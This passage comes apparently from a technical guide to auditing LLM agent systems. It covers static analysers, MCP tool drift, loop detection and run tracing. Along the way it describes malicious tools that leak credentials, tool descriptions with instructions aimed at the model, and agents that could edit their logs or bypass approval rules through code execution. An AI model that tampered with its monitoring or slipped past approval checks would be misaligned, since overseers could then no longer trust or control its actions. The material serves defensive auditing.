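In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but AgentFlow treated the tool at its end as more dangerous than it was. Thirteen of these tools read local files without changing them, seven made read-only database queries, and five were calculators that could not run general code. A better list of sensitive tools would remove most of these alarms without changing the graph. But whether file reading belongs on the list depends on the auditor's concern, because an agent that can read any file and send messages can leak a password without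 changing any files.

The kind of operation does not settle the matter either. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that all run a system command. One passes on the text it receives, one overwrites that text with a constant, and one accepts only commands on a list. An analyser that looks only for command execution would treat all three alike. Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, also traces where each operation's input comes from and looks for checks on it. It found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories, with evidence of a relevant input source for 41% and signs of a check for 13%.

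Cui also reproduced 22 behaviours from a smaller pilot group. Twenty had adequate guards under the conditions tested, one was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The pilot is too small to give a rate for all 23,866 operations, but it shows why a sensitive operation should be investigated before it is called a vulnerability.

In the other half of the audit, Wang and colleagues inspected 100 unreported agents with privileged tools and found the nine missed risks mentioned earlier (a later section explains why they were missed). The share of all risks that AgentFlow finds can't be calculated as 73 / (73 + 9), or 89%, because Wang and colleagues chose to inspect 100 from each group, reported and unreported, and the full groups may differ greatly in size.

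Estimating recall requires the total number of unreported agents with privileged tools, which the paper does not give. Suppose that 73% of the 4,357 findings are real, or about 3,180. With 1,000 unreported agents, a miss rate of 9% would mean 90 missed risks and a recall of 97%. With 10,000, it would mean 900 missed risks and a recall of 78%. These estimates are rough because each finding is a path and each miss is an agent, and one agent can have many paths.

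### Checking a workflow against a rule

The prompt-to-tool query ignores approval rules, so it reports the path to the mail server whether or not a person has to approve each email. Agentproof, the analyser that reads exported workflow graphs, can check whether sensitive tools are reachable without human review. The user names the sensitive tools, and Agentproof deletes every human-review node from the graph and searches from the entry point. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path avoids review.

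Agentproof does not support the OpenAI SDK, but the same search works on AgentFlow's graph of the example. With the approval node removed, a search from ResearchAgent reaches `web_search` and OpsAgent but not `send_email`, so every route to the mail server requires approval. If a developer gave ResearchAgent a second mail tool without an approval rule, the search would find that tool.

That search is an optional version of one of six structural checks. In its basic form, the check asks only whether the workflow contains a human-review step at all. The other five checks ask whether:

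- the entry point leads to every exit
- every node that a run can reach leads to some exit
- every node other than an exit has a successor
- every edge out of a routing node has a condition
- every tool node names its tools

When a check fails because of a dead end, Agentproof prints a path to it. In one example, a developer forgets to connect the step that drafts an email to the step that sends it, so normal-priority messages stop at the draft without raising an error. A test would reveal this only if it included a normal-priority message.

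Users can also write rules about the order of events. Xavier and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program that fetches personal data must anonymise it within three steps. Agentproof turns the rule into a finite automaton, a small machine whose state records how many steps have passed since the fetch and whether the program has broken the rule. Agentproof then explores every reachable combination of workflow node and automaton state. There are finitely many combinations, so this covers all paths through the graph, including loops.

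Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found that five had structural defects and ten had no human review. They classify some of those ten as arguable because the tasks carried little risk. They also checked 15 ordering rules against the graphs and against ten random simulated runs of each workflow. The graph check found a missing review step on a path that the simulated runs happened not to take.

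The test shows that the checks work on small graphs of 5 to 12 nodes, but it does not measure how often real programs have defects. Agentproof also treats every conditional edge as one that a run can follow, even if two conditions contradict each other. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

### Loops that nothing reliably stops

Agentproof can detect a cycle that has no exit. Most agent loops do have one, because they end when the model stops requesting tools, but nothing guarantees that it will stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting fault an infinite agentic loop, meaning a cycle that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls or handoffs without an effective limit. Such a loop can run up a large bill from a single request.

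The two-agent program is safe in this respect because the SDK limits the number of turns in a run. But suppose that a developer adds these lines at the end:

```python
while not notified(result):
    result = await Runner.run(research_agent,
        "The notice has not gone out. Try again.", session=session)
```

The function `notified` checks whether the final answer confirms the email. The SDK still limits the turns in each run, but nothing limits the number of runs. If the mail server is down, the program keeps starting new runs, and the stored conversation grows with each one.

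IAL-Scan, the analyser that Hou and colleagues built, looks for such cases in a graph of its own, the Agentic Loop Dependence Graph. Its nodes represent the following:

- scopes, such as functions and workflows
- controllers that decide whether to continue, such as loops and retry handlers
- costly calls to models, tools or agents
- updates that make stored data grow

The edges include ordinary control flow and calls, transitions supplied by the framework, and feedback edges that lead back to an earlier step. The analysis has four steps:

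1. IAL-Scan finds groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other, as well as single nodes that lead back to themselves. Each is a possible loop.
2. It keeps those that a run can reach and that contain agent actions, costly calls or growing data.
3. It identifies what decides whether the loop continues and looks for a limit that covers the whole loop. In the example, the turn limit covers the loop inside `Runner.run` but not the `while` loop around it.
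4. A language model reviews ambiguous cases. It can remove a candidate but cannot add one.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories that use at least one of eight frameworks. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of the reports, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops, but each was subject to a limit that IAL-Scan had not recognised.

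One confirmed case is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds a message asking for a proper answer and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Across all 68 cases, the most common patterns were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents without a turn limit (14). The researchers confirmed the cases by reading code, so it is unknown how often these loops fail to stop in practice.

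Precision depends on the language model. In three runs on the 264 projects, the code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but IAL-Scan made 74, 73 and 70 reports, of which 68, 64 and 60 were confirmed. Precision in the third run was therefore 86%. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, IAL-Scan made 136 reports that included only 41 of the 68 confirmed cases.

To look for loops that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues also had the coding agent Codex and a plain language model search the same 264 projects. These two searches raised alerts at 239 further places, seven of which were real loops. Seven is a minimum, because nobody checked the other 6,285 repositories, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

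### Faults inside the components

AgentFlow's graph represents each tool as a single node, so `web_search` would have the same node and edges even if it also read a password file and sent it to a stranger. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) presents a weather tool that does this even though its description mentions only a forecast. The paper cites earlier studies in which the descriptions of 10% to 13% of MCP tools did not match their code.

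Their analyser therefore uses a tool's code to determine what the tool can do. A language model interprets what the code analysis cannot settle, but its output cannot override facts the analysis has established. The analyser also follows data between tools. In one of their examples, two tools that look harmless separately expose an access token when used together, because a news tool stores its token in shared memory and a settings tool later sends the entire memory to another server.

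Across 43 real agents, Santra and colleagues found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials and confirmed by hand that each exists in the code. They built working exploits for ten of their findings. The analyser also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which only a separate AI agent checked.

Many faults simply make an agent fail. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Detecting the Defects of the Large Language Model-based Autonomous Agents*, collected 6,854 posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, analysed the 331 that described a relevant fault with a known cause, and derived eight types of defect. Their scanner, Agentable, combines a graph of the code with a language model. They ran it on 84 agent projects and checked a sample of its reports:

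| Defect | Reports | Confirmed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model unsuited to the agent's task | 76 | 40 of 43 |
| Missing or misleading tool name or description | 110 | 47 of 52 |
| No handling of malformed model output | 56 | 27 of 36 |
| Tool that returns nothing or has a faulty implementation | 140 | 46 of 57 |
| Tool name or result that accidentally triggers an action | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| No error handling around tool calls | 21 | 16 of 17 |
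| Faulty call to the model's interface | 139 | 49 of 57 |
| Package shared by the agent and a tool | 345 | 75 of 75 |

Agentable's overall precision was 88.8%, but the last row inflates this figure. Source code alone does not show whether two components need conflicting versions of a package, so Agentable warns about every shared package, and the researchers counted each warning as correct. Without that row, precision is 86%.

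Agentable also found 71 of 78 planted defects. Ning and colleagues made all 78 test agents by modifying one project, with one defect in each, so the 91% recall may not hold for other code. Agentable does not support multi-agent systems as a whole, but it can find faults in their individual agents. In the two-agent program, it should report `web_search` because the model gets no description of what that tool is for.

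Agent Audit, a security scanner, reads Python code as well as the configuration files that connect an agent to MCP servers, which the graph-based tools ignore. It looks for exposed passwords and excessive permissions. In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested it on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Of two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both with no false alarms.

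This benchmark supports the claim that general-purpose scanners lack rules for agents, since neither Semgrep nor Bandit found any of the MCP vulnerabilities. It doesn't establish that the detection rate would be 95% on other programs, because Zhang and colleagues assembled the benchmark themselves, partly from published flaws that a developer of such a scanner would know about. Even with a random sample, detecting 40 of 42 vulnerabilities would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 84% and 99%. The six false alarms are an equally poor guide to ordinary use, where most scanned code has no flaws.

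## Finding the parts of an agent that its source code does not show

A search of the recovered topology can find only the tools and connections that the analyser put into it. Wang and colleagues attribute the nine risks that AgentFlow missed in their audit mainly to four causes. They describe none of the nine cases and give no count per cause, so the examples in the middle column are only plausible ones:

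| Cause | Possible example | What the graph lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Custom command wrapper | A tool calls the project's own `run_safely()`, which passes text to the system shell | Any sign that the tool runs commands |
| Dynamic tool binding or custom orchestration | The program assembles an agent's tool list while running | The connection between agent and tool |
| LangGraph-specific state and tool bindings | One node writes an address into the shared state, and another passes it to a tool | The data flow into the tool |
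| Custom multi-tool wrapper | A single `office` tool searches, sends or deletes, depending on an argument | The separate actions behind the tool |

In most such cases the relevant code exists, but the analyser fails to interpret it. Other parts of an agent are not in the repository. They are stored on a server, in a database or in a file on the user's computer, or the model writes them during the run.

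### Tools on an MCP server

If the mail server's operator adds a `delete_attachment` tool a month after an audit, OpsAgent's model can request it in the next run, but a new scan of the source would produce the same nine nodes and 25 edges.

If the code contains a server address, or a command that starts a server, with no tool names beside it, the agent may have tools that the code does not show. The analyst can request the list from the server with the protocol's `tools/list` request, which runs neither the agent nor any tool. The analyst should use the deployed agent's credentials because, according to the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may return different tools for different credentials. For example, a test account might get only `send_email` while the agent's own account also gets `delete_attachment`.

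A single request may not show every tool an agent can use. A post in *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes servers that at first offer only a login tool or a tool for discovering others, and register the rest later. The thread also discusses a client that ignores the server's notice that its tools have changed, so the model never gets some of the tools the server has.

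The list can also go out of date. Since the July revision of the protocol, each list comes with a value called `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh. The Python library sets this to zero by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. A server can announce changes, but only to clients that have subscribed to them, as the Model Context Protocol's *Notifications* explains. An analyst therefore has to subscribe, or request the list regularly and compare it with a saved copy.

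The `inspect` command in Agent Audit, the scanner built by Zhang and colleagues, connects to a running server and lists its tools without calling them. It searches the tool descriptions for instructions aimed at the model, addresses to which data could leak, and attempts to influence other tools. It also looks for tools on different servers with nearly identical names, since a malicious tool can be disguised as a trusted one.

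Zhang and colleagues describe the command only for servers that communicate over stdio, the standard input and output of a local process. The example's mail server has a web address, so the analyst would need another client to request its list of tools. Connecting over stdio normally means starting the server's program, so an unfamiliar server belongs in a sandbox even if the analyst only wants that list.

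A developer can also close the gap by having the agent program pass the model only the server tools named in its code. OpsAgent's model would then not get `delete_attachment` until somebody edited the source, and an analyser could read the permitted names there.

### How often the tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how tools change, using 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. Of the tools in the servers' initial versions, developers had modified 32.5% and dropped 22.1% by the latest version. These figures cover each server's whole release history, so they don't show how many tools change in a month. They also leave out tools that developers added later, although additions and rewritten descriptions were the main changes in these packages.

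Such changes can affect what an agent does. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers and then gave agents the same tasks as before. GPT-5.4's task performance fell by 13.7%. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the harm, while removing redundant tools had almost no effect.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the August 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry, the public directory of servers. The snapshot contains no tool definitions, so nobody can use it to look up which tools a server offered last month. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, package or address, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but users can't tell from the registry whether a move was a migration or a takeover.

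*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found much less change than Kraishan did. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. The results are compatible because Kraishan counted changes over up to eleven months and only in servers that had published several versions. Neither study observed the tool lists that servers send to agents, and the registry's descriptions are short summaries of whole servers.

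Bharti also found that the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, but rechecking only those would catch just a fifth of the previously observed servers whose descriptions changed in a later period. Bharti recommends comparing a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and periodically checking the entire registry. For an agent that uses only a few servers, checking every tool list each day takes little work.

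A tool's behavior can change even when the list of tools doesn't. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares how two releases of GitHub's MCP server handle the same request to create a repository. If the request contains only a name, the older release creates a public repository and the newer one creates a private repository. The tool's description also changed between these releases, so comparing the lists would reveal a difference. However, the paper also reports releases of other servers that handle the same call differently even though the relevant descriptions are identical.

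In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the server versions stayed fixed. Their method records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, later sends a random selection of those inputs again, and compares the results. If a tool normally gives the same response to the same input, and a change affects a share *q* of inputs, the probability that *m* random tests all miss the change is (1 − *q*)^*m*. Reducing this probability below 5% takes 29 tests when *q* is 10% and 299 when *q* is 1%.

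The calculation holds only for inputs like those in the test set. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, two of ten altered tools always passed because no stored input triggered the difference. A tool that copied every email to a stranger but returned the usual reply would pass too. The method also requires calling the tools. This is harmless for `web_search`, but calling `send_email` would send real emails unless the analyst had a test account.

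### Prompts and tool lists loaded at run time

A developer could move OpsAgent's settings into a database:

```python
profile = database.load("OpsAgent")
ops_agent = Agent(name="OpsAgent", model="gpt-4o",
    instructions=profile.prompt,
    tools=[TOOLS[name] for name in profile.tools])
```

An analyser can still find OpsAgent in the source code, but it can't see the agent's instructions or which tools the agent has, because those are stored in a database row. Anyone who can edit that row can give OpsAgent another tool without a code review. A reader can recognise this setup by a function call, a lookup or an environment variable where the original program has fixed text or a fixed list.

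How much an analyser can recover depends on how `TOOLS` is defined. If it is a dictionary in the source with six functions, OpsAgent can have at most those six, and an over-approximating analyser can connect it to all of them. If the program imports functions by name while running, the source puts no useful limit on which tools OpsAgent can have. The analyst then has to read the row in the deployed database, or run only the part of the program that builds the agents and print their tool lists. Both methods give the settings at one moment, so the record should include the date.

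Conditional connections are easier to handle. If the program adds the mail server only when the setting `MAIL_ENABLED` is true, the graph should keep the connection and attach the condition to it. The analyst can then look up the setting in the deployed system. The graph should treat handoffs between agents the same way. AgentFlow supports dynamic routing when the code lists the possible next agents, but if the program computes an agent's name from free text, the code may not contain such a list.

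### Wrappers that no registry contains

Some developers write the agent loop themselves:

```python
reply = ask_model(prompt)
ACTIONS[reply["action"]](**reply["arguments"])
```

These two lines let a model pick and call a tool, but they contain none of the framework constructs in AgentFlow's registry. A reader can recognize this kind of tool call by finding where model output selects a function or becomes part of a command.

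An analyst can find such places by listing every operation that runs a command, sends data out or changes a file, then tracing each operation's inputs backwards to see whether a model's output can reach it. This works whatever the developer named the wrapper. Adding the wrapper to the registry lets later scans detect it. An entry for a multi-tool wrapper should create one node per action, because otherwise the graph does not show whether an agent can only search or can also delete.

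### Configuration files and installed skills

Wang and colleagues exclude finished agent products, such as Claude Code, and agents made in low-code builders, such as Dify, from AgentFlow's scope. A coding agent like Claude Code consists largely of a general-purpose harness, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes as the layer that hosts and coordinates an agent's memory, skills and protocols. Configuration files can supply its instructions, permissions and MCP servers. The same harness can therefore have access to email on one computer and only to local files on another, even though its source code is identical on both.

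A skill is a reusable package of procedures and guidance for the model, sometimes with scripts. Installing one adds files to a folder that the harness reads. The text of a skill can change how the model uses its existing tools even if it adds no new ones, so the graph should have a data-flow edge from the skill to the agent.

A configuration file is often easier to analyse than Python. In a made-up format, OpsAgent might look like this:

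```yaml
OpsAgent:
  instructions: Send the notices you are asked for.
  mcp_servers: [mail]
  require_approval: always
```

If the source code loads agent definitions or instructions from a folder, the analyst has to examine the computer on which the agent runs. Finding every file that applies is difficult because settings can come from the project folder, the user's home folder and an employer's central policy, and one may override another. The resulting topology describes only that installation.

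Agent Audit can do part of this work. It supports nine MCP configuration formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code and Cursor, and looks for missing authentication and changes from a baseline. For skills, the analyst should read both the text and the scripts and save a hash of each file so that later changes are visible.

### Code and agents created during a run

An agent can also create other agents. Suppose that ResearchAgent had this tool:

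```python
@function_tool
async def delegate(role: str, task: str) -> str:
    helper = Agent(name=role, instructions=task, tools=[web_search])
    return (await Runner.run(helper, task)).final_output
```

The source contains one new `Agent` call, but a run might create no helpers or fifty, each with a name and instructions written by the model. The code still determines their tools, and it gives every helper only web search. A single template node labeled "any number" represents this correctly. If the model also chose the helpers' tools, the template would need a connection to every tool the program could supply. An `Agent` call inside a tool function or a loop is the sign that a program creates agents at run time.

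Tools that execute model-written code are harder to represent. If ResearchAgent had a `run_python` tool, the graph would gain one capability node, but the model could write code that reads any file and uses any credentials available to that process. The code might also contact the mail server directly. The approval rule covers only calls made through the MCP tool, so the earlier conclusion that no email goes out without approval would no longer hold.

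Calls to `exec`, `eval` or `subprocess` are signs of a tool that runs code written by the model. The analyst cannot list the code that a model will write, but can read the configuration of the sandbox where that code runs. The folders, network addresses and credentials available in the sandbox limit what the code can do. They also show where agents could exchange messages without a declared connection, as agents did in a July 2026 incident that a later section describes.

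### Marking the recovered topology

An analyst can mark each node and connection in one of three ways:

- **Known:** the source code, or a saved file whose version is fixed, determines it.
- **Conditional:** it depends on a setting or outside source, and the analyst has either the possible values or the value on a particular date.
- **Unknown:** something outside the source determines it, and the analyst has not been able to read or limit it.

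Unknown parts should stay in the graph, because leaving them out would hide things the program can do. If a search reaches an unknown node, it cannot rule out a dangerous action behind that node. It can still show that a person must approve the action if every route to it passes through a known approval rule.

For the two-agent program, the marks are:

| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, their instructions and the handoff | Known | The source contains them in full |
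| Approval for every call to the mail server | Known | The source sets it to "always" |
| `send_email` as the server's only tool | Conditional | The server's list can change after the analyst reads it |
| Text from earlier runs in the session | Conditional | It depends on the contents of `memory.db` |
| What the server does with an email | Unknown | The server's code is not available |

The following checklist produces these marks for other programs:

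1. Trace every agent, prompt, tool and handoff to its definition. Mark it as known if the repository contains the whole definition.
2. For each condition, database entry, configuration file and skill, look up the value in the deployed system. Mark the part as conditional and record the source and date, or mark it as unknown if the value is inaccessible.
3. Request each MCP server's tool list with the agent's credentials and save a copy. Mark the list as conditional, and mark the tools' behaviour as unknown unless the server's code is available or tests have covered it.
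4. Trace commands, outgoing data and file changes back to any model output that can reach them. Add missing wrappers to the registry and scan again.
5. For tools that run code or create agents, record the limits set by the sandbox or the template. Mark whatever these do not limit as unknown.
6. Beside every conditional or unknown part, write down who can change it without editing the source and when to check it again.

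## Recording a run: where to attach the recorder and what to write down

Analysts can learn some things from a recorded run that they can't determine from the source code. If the record of Tuesday's run includes the mail server's tool list, an analyst can check whether `delete_attachment` was on it that day. Whether the record includes the list depends on where the developer attached the recorder and which fields it writes.

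### The run as a tree of spans

Recorders usually break a trajectory into spans. A span is one timed operation, such as a model call, linked to the operation that started it. Oracle's *Open Agent Specification Tracing (Agent Spec Tracing)* defines a trace as the tree of spans for a whole execution. This is the tree for Tuesday's run of the two-agent program, with invented times and contents:

```
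invoke_workflow                            0.0–250.0 s
├─ invoke_agent ResearchAgent              0.0–4.0 s
│  ├─ chat gpt-4o                          0.0–1.1 s
│  │    input:  instructions, Alice's request, tool descriptions
│  │    output: web_search(query="updates this week")
│  ├─ execute_tool web_search              1.1–1.9 s
│  │    result: titles and summaries of three pages
│  ├─ chat gpt-4o                          1.9–3.9 s
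│  │    output: transfer to OpsAgent
│  └─ handoff                              3.9–4.0 s
│       ResearchAgent to OpsAgent, whole conversation
└─ invoke_agent OpsAgent                   4.0–250.0 s
   ├─ chat gpt-4o                          4.0–5.6 s
   │    output: send_email(to="alice@example.com", text="...")
   ├─ approval send_email                  5.6–247.6 s
   │    rule: always; decision: approved; by: J. Smith
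   ├─ execute_tool send_email              247.6–248.4 s
   │    result: accepted, message 8812
   └─ chat gpt-4o                          248.4–250.0 s
        output: final answer that Alice has been notified
```

An analyst can read from the tree that the run spent 242 of its 250 seconds waiting for a person.

The recorder writes eleven separate records, and a viewer assembles the tree from them. Each record contains the identifiers of the trace, the span and the parent span. The record for the email might look like this, although real identifiers are longer:

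```json
{"trace_id": "7f3a", "span_id": "10", "parent_id": "07",
 "name": "execute_tool send_email",
 "start": 247.6, "end": 248.4, "status": "ok",
 "attributes": {
   "gen_ai.tool.name": "send_email",
   "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"to": "alice@example.com", "text": "..."},
   "gen_ai.tool.call.result": "accepted, message 8812"}}
```

OpenAI's interface calls the mail server, so a recorder inside the program has to build this span from what the interface returns, and the span's times may be approximate.

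A parent link does not record what influenced a step. The tree looks the same whether or not a web page changed the wording of the email, so the analyst has to compare the text of the search results with the text of the email. Even a match may not explain enough, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

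The shape of the tree also depends on the recorder. This recorder places OpsAgent beside ResearchAgent because ResearchAgent had finished. Another could place OpsAgent under ResearchAgent because ResearchAgent's model requested the handoff. When comparing traces from two recorders, it is therefore safer to match spans by agent and operation than by depth.

### What each record needs

The fields below are enough to reconstruct Tuesday's run and to find the code that produced it:

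| Fields | Example | What an analyst can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, span and parent identifiers | `7f3a`, `10`, `07` | Where the step belongs |
| Start, end and status | 247.6 s, 248.4 s, ok | How long it took and whether it failed |
| Agent name and program version | OpsAgent, commit `e41b` | Which source code to compare with the run |
| Model requested and model that answered | `gpt-4o` and a dated version of it | Whether the provider switched versions |
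| Messages, instructions and tool definitions | The full input of each model call | What the model had to work with |
| Tool name, call identifier, arguments and result | `send_email`, Alice's address, the reply | What the agent did |
| Handoff source, target and contents | ResearchAgent, OpsAgent, the conversation | How OpsAgent came to act |
| Approval rule, arguments shown, decision and person | "Always", the draft, approved, J. Smith | Who allowed the action |
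| Session | `research-memory` | Which earlier runs could have influenced this one |

The email tool's arguments are recorded in both the approval span and the tool span, so the analyst can check that the person approved the same text that the mail server received. The session name links traces from different days, which helps because the cause of a strange email on Tuesday may be in Monday's trace.

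Full prompts and results are also the bulkiest and most sensitive fields, and a later section covers which of them to keep.

### OpenTelemetry's names for these fields

Two recorders can save the same fact under different names, so a query for one name will miss records that use the other. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing common names for agent data. *AgentOps* (2024), an early proposal by Dong, Lu and Zhu for what to record, has separate spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls.

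OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define two agent spans. `create_agent` is mainly for agents that a remote service hosts, and `invoke_agent` covers each time an agent runs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* name a model call after the operation and the model, as in `chat gpt-4o`. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 of the conventions added `invoke_workflow` and separated agents in the same process from remote ones.

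With these additions, OpenTelemetry lists nine predefined operations. None of them is a handoff or an approval, so a developer who wants spans for those has to invent names, as in the tree above. The software vendor TinyFish also criticises the conventions for identifying the agent that ran but not who authorised it to act.

In OpenTelemetry, messages, instructions and tool definitions are opt-in fields. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and advises against recording tool definitions by default because of their size. A library that follows the defaults would record that OpsAgent called `gpt-4o` with 900 input tokens, but not the input itself. That record is enough to draw much of the observed topology, but not to explain why Alice got the wrong message.

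The names can still change because OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have the status "Development", although OpenTelemetry itself is well established. OpenTelemetry has moved the conventions to their own repository and no longer maintains the old page, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. In August 2026 that repository still had the Development status and no official release, according to the vendor TrueFoundry.

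OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording libraries to keep emitting the old version of its conventions by default, and users set an environment variable to get the newest one. Version 1.37 renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a program with two recording libraries can easily produce both names. Saving the version of the conventions with each trace lets an analyst translate the names later.

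### Two research recorders and a security standard

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, sort records by what they call surfaces:

- **Operational:** calls to the agent's methods, with arguments, results and duration
- **Cognitive:** prompts, model outputs, and any plan or reasoning that the output contains
- **Contextual:** requests to outside systems such as websites, databases and file stores

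Every record has the same outer fields, including the surface, the time, and the trace and span identifiers. In Tuesday's run, the request to the search engine would be contextual and the prompt that led to it cognitive. (The reasoning in a model's output may not be the real cause of an action, a problem that a later section takes up.)

AgentTrace writes one record when a method starts and another when it completes or fails. If the program crashes in between, the first record survives in a local file. A recorder that writes a span only when the span ends would have no record of the unfinished operation.

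AgentTrace can also change the run it records. If a model's output contains a marked reasoning segment, the tool logs the segment and returns the answer without it, so a program that reads that segment would behave differently with the recorder on. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low, but they publish no measurements and no test on a real agent.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that builds on OpenTelemetry and can also inject faults into a run. In the paper's running example, a Planner sends a plan to a Coder. The tool records a session span for the run, segment spans for the planning and coding phases, and a step span for each agent. Spans for model calls, tool calls, and messages sent and received sit below these.

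The message spans fill the gap that OpenTelemetry leaves for handoffs. Each contains the source agent, the target agent, a message identifier, a short preview and a SHA-256 hash. If the hash at the Coder differs from the hash at the Planner, something altered the message on the way. The hash does not show what changed, and even a single extra space changes it.

When llmmas-otel injects a fault, such as a tool timeout, the affected span keeps its normal type and place in the tree. Extra fields record the type of fault and the rule that triggered it, so readers can distinguish the test from a real failure. The developer has to mark phases, steps and messages in the code, and an unmarked message gets no span.

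| Item | OpenTelemetry | AgentTrace | llmmas-otel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Full text, opt-in | Recorded | Optional preview and hash |
| Model outputs | Full text, opt-in | Recorded, with reasoning separated | No field among the main ones |
| Tool calls | Name, arguments and result | Summaries of arguments and results | Name, call identifier, optional preview and hash of the arguments |
| Handoffs | No operation of their own | No field of their own | Linked send and receive spans |
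| Approvals | No operation of their own | No field of their own | No field among the main ones |
| Token counts | Yes | Yes | No field among the main ones |

All three lack a standard place for the approval, although for an auditor it may be the most important step in Tuesday's run.

The Agent Observability Standard (AOS) from the security foundation OWASP covers more than recording. It requires agents to be inspectable, traceable and instrumentable, according to Joch's *AOS Conformance*, the documentation of a third-party implementation. To make agents traceable, OWASP's *AOS tracing with Open Telemetry* maps each step to an OpenTelemetry span, and its *AOS tracing with OCSF* maps the same activity to OCSF, a format for security events that companies' monitoring tools can read.

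OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes an agent bill of materials (BOM) that is updated as the agent changes. This could supply some of the deployment details missing from the source code, because OpsAgent would publish the mail server's current tools. But the agent program produces this inventory, so it can omit whatever the program fails to report.

An instrumentable agent has hooks, which are points where outside software can intervene. OWASP gives the example of a hook on tool requests, connected to a "guardian agent" that enforces policies. To block an email, the hook has to return a decision before the email is sent. Every call therefore waits for the guardian, and the developer must decide what happens when it doesn't respond.

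### Recording inside the agent program

The easiest place to attach a recorder is the framework. Many frameworks let a developer register callbacks, which are functions that the framework calls when a step starts or ends. The OpenAI SDK's built-in tracing works at this level and can record handoffs directly, because the framework carries them out. Recording this way takes a few lines of setup and adds a little processing time to each step.

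A recorder that relies on callbacks captures only what the framework handles. The SDK can record that `web_search` ran, with its query and result, but not which websites the function contacted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single shell command bypasses this kind of recorder. If a tool runs `build.sh`, the recorder logs one span, whatever else the script starts. The recorder also captures nothing when a developer writes the agent loop by hand, and a new version of the framework can rename or remove the callbacks the recorder needs.

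A finished product may produce its own trace. For example, Honeycomb, a company that stores and displays traces, reports that Claude Code can export OpenTelemetry data. Such a trace helps analysts who cannot edit the agent's code, but the product's maker decides which steps the trace includes.

Patching client libraries works even if the agent doesn't use a framework. When the program starts, the recorder replaces functions in the libraries that contact the model provider, websites or databases. Each replacement records the request, calls the original function, and records the response. AgentTrace uses OpenTelemetry's patches for common Python libraries, such as `requests` and `redis`, to capture its contextual surface.

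In the two-agent program, such patches would capture the full input and output of every model call. They would also capture the request that `web_search` sends to the search engine, if they covered the library it uses. A handoff would appear only as a tool request in a model's output. The patches do not cover programs that a tool starts, or libraries that nobody has patched.

Patches can fail without an error message. If a program imports a function under another name before the recorder starts, as `mail_tools` did in an earlier example, that name may still refer to the original function. A library update that moves the function can have the same effect. The easiest safeguard is to do a test run with one known model call and one known web request, and check that both appear in the trace.

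Recorders inside the program are also vulnerable to tampering, because an agent that can run commands with the program's permissions may be able to edit the log or switch the recorder off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few that reported protecting traces against tampering. Sending each record to another computer as soon as it is made reduces the risk, because the agent cannot easily change records that have already been sent.

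### A proxy in front of the model provider

Developers can also send model requests through a proxy, a server that records each request and forwards it to the provider. They only need to change the address to which the agent program sends its requests, and the same proxy works for agents written in any programming language. The proxy can record prompts, tool descriptions, model outputs and token counts.

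A proxy also captures most tool results, because the program includes them in the next prompt. It misses only the last result before a crash, because no prompt follows. The proxy cannot confirm that a tool's result matches what the tool did, and it records information about files or websites only if that information appears in the conversation.

Grouping the requests by run is harder, because four model requests from Tuesday's run reach the proxy mixed with those of other users. If the program adds a trace identifier to each request, the proxy can use it to sort them. Otherwise, the proxy can look for requests that begin with the text of an earlier one, since each turn extends the same conversation. This method fails when the program shortens old messages or when two runs start from identical text.

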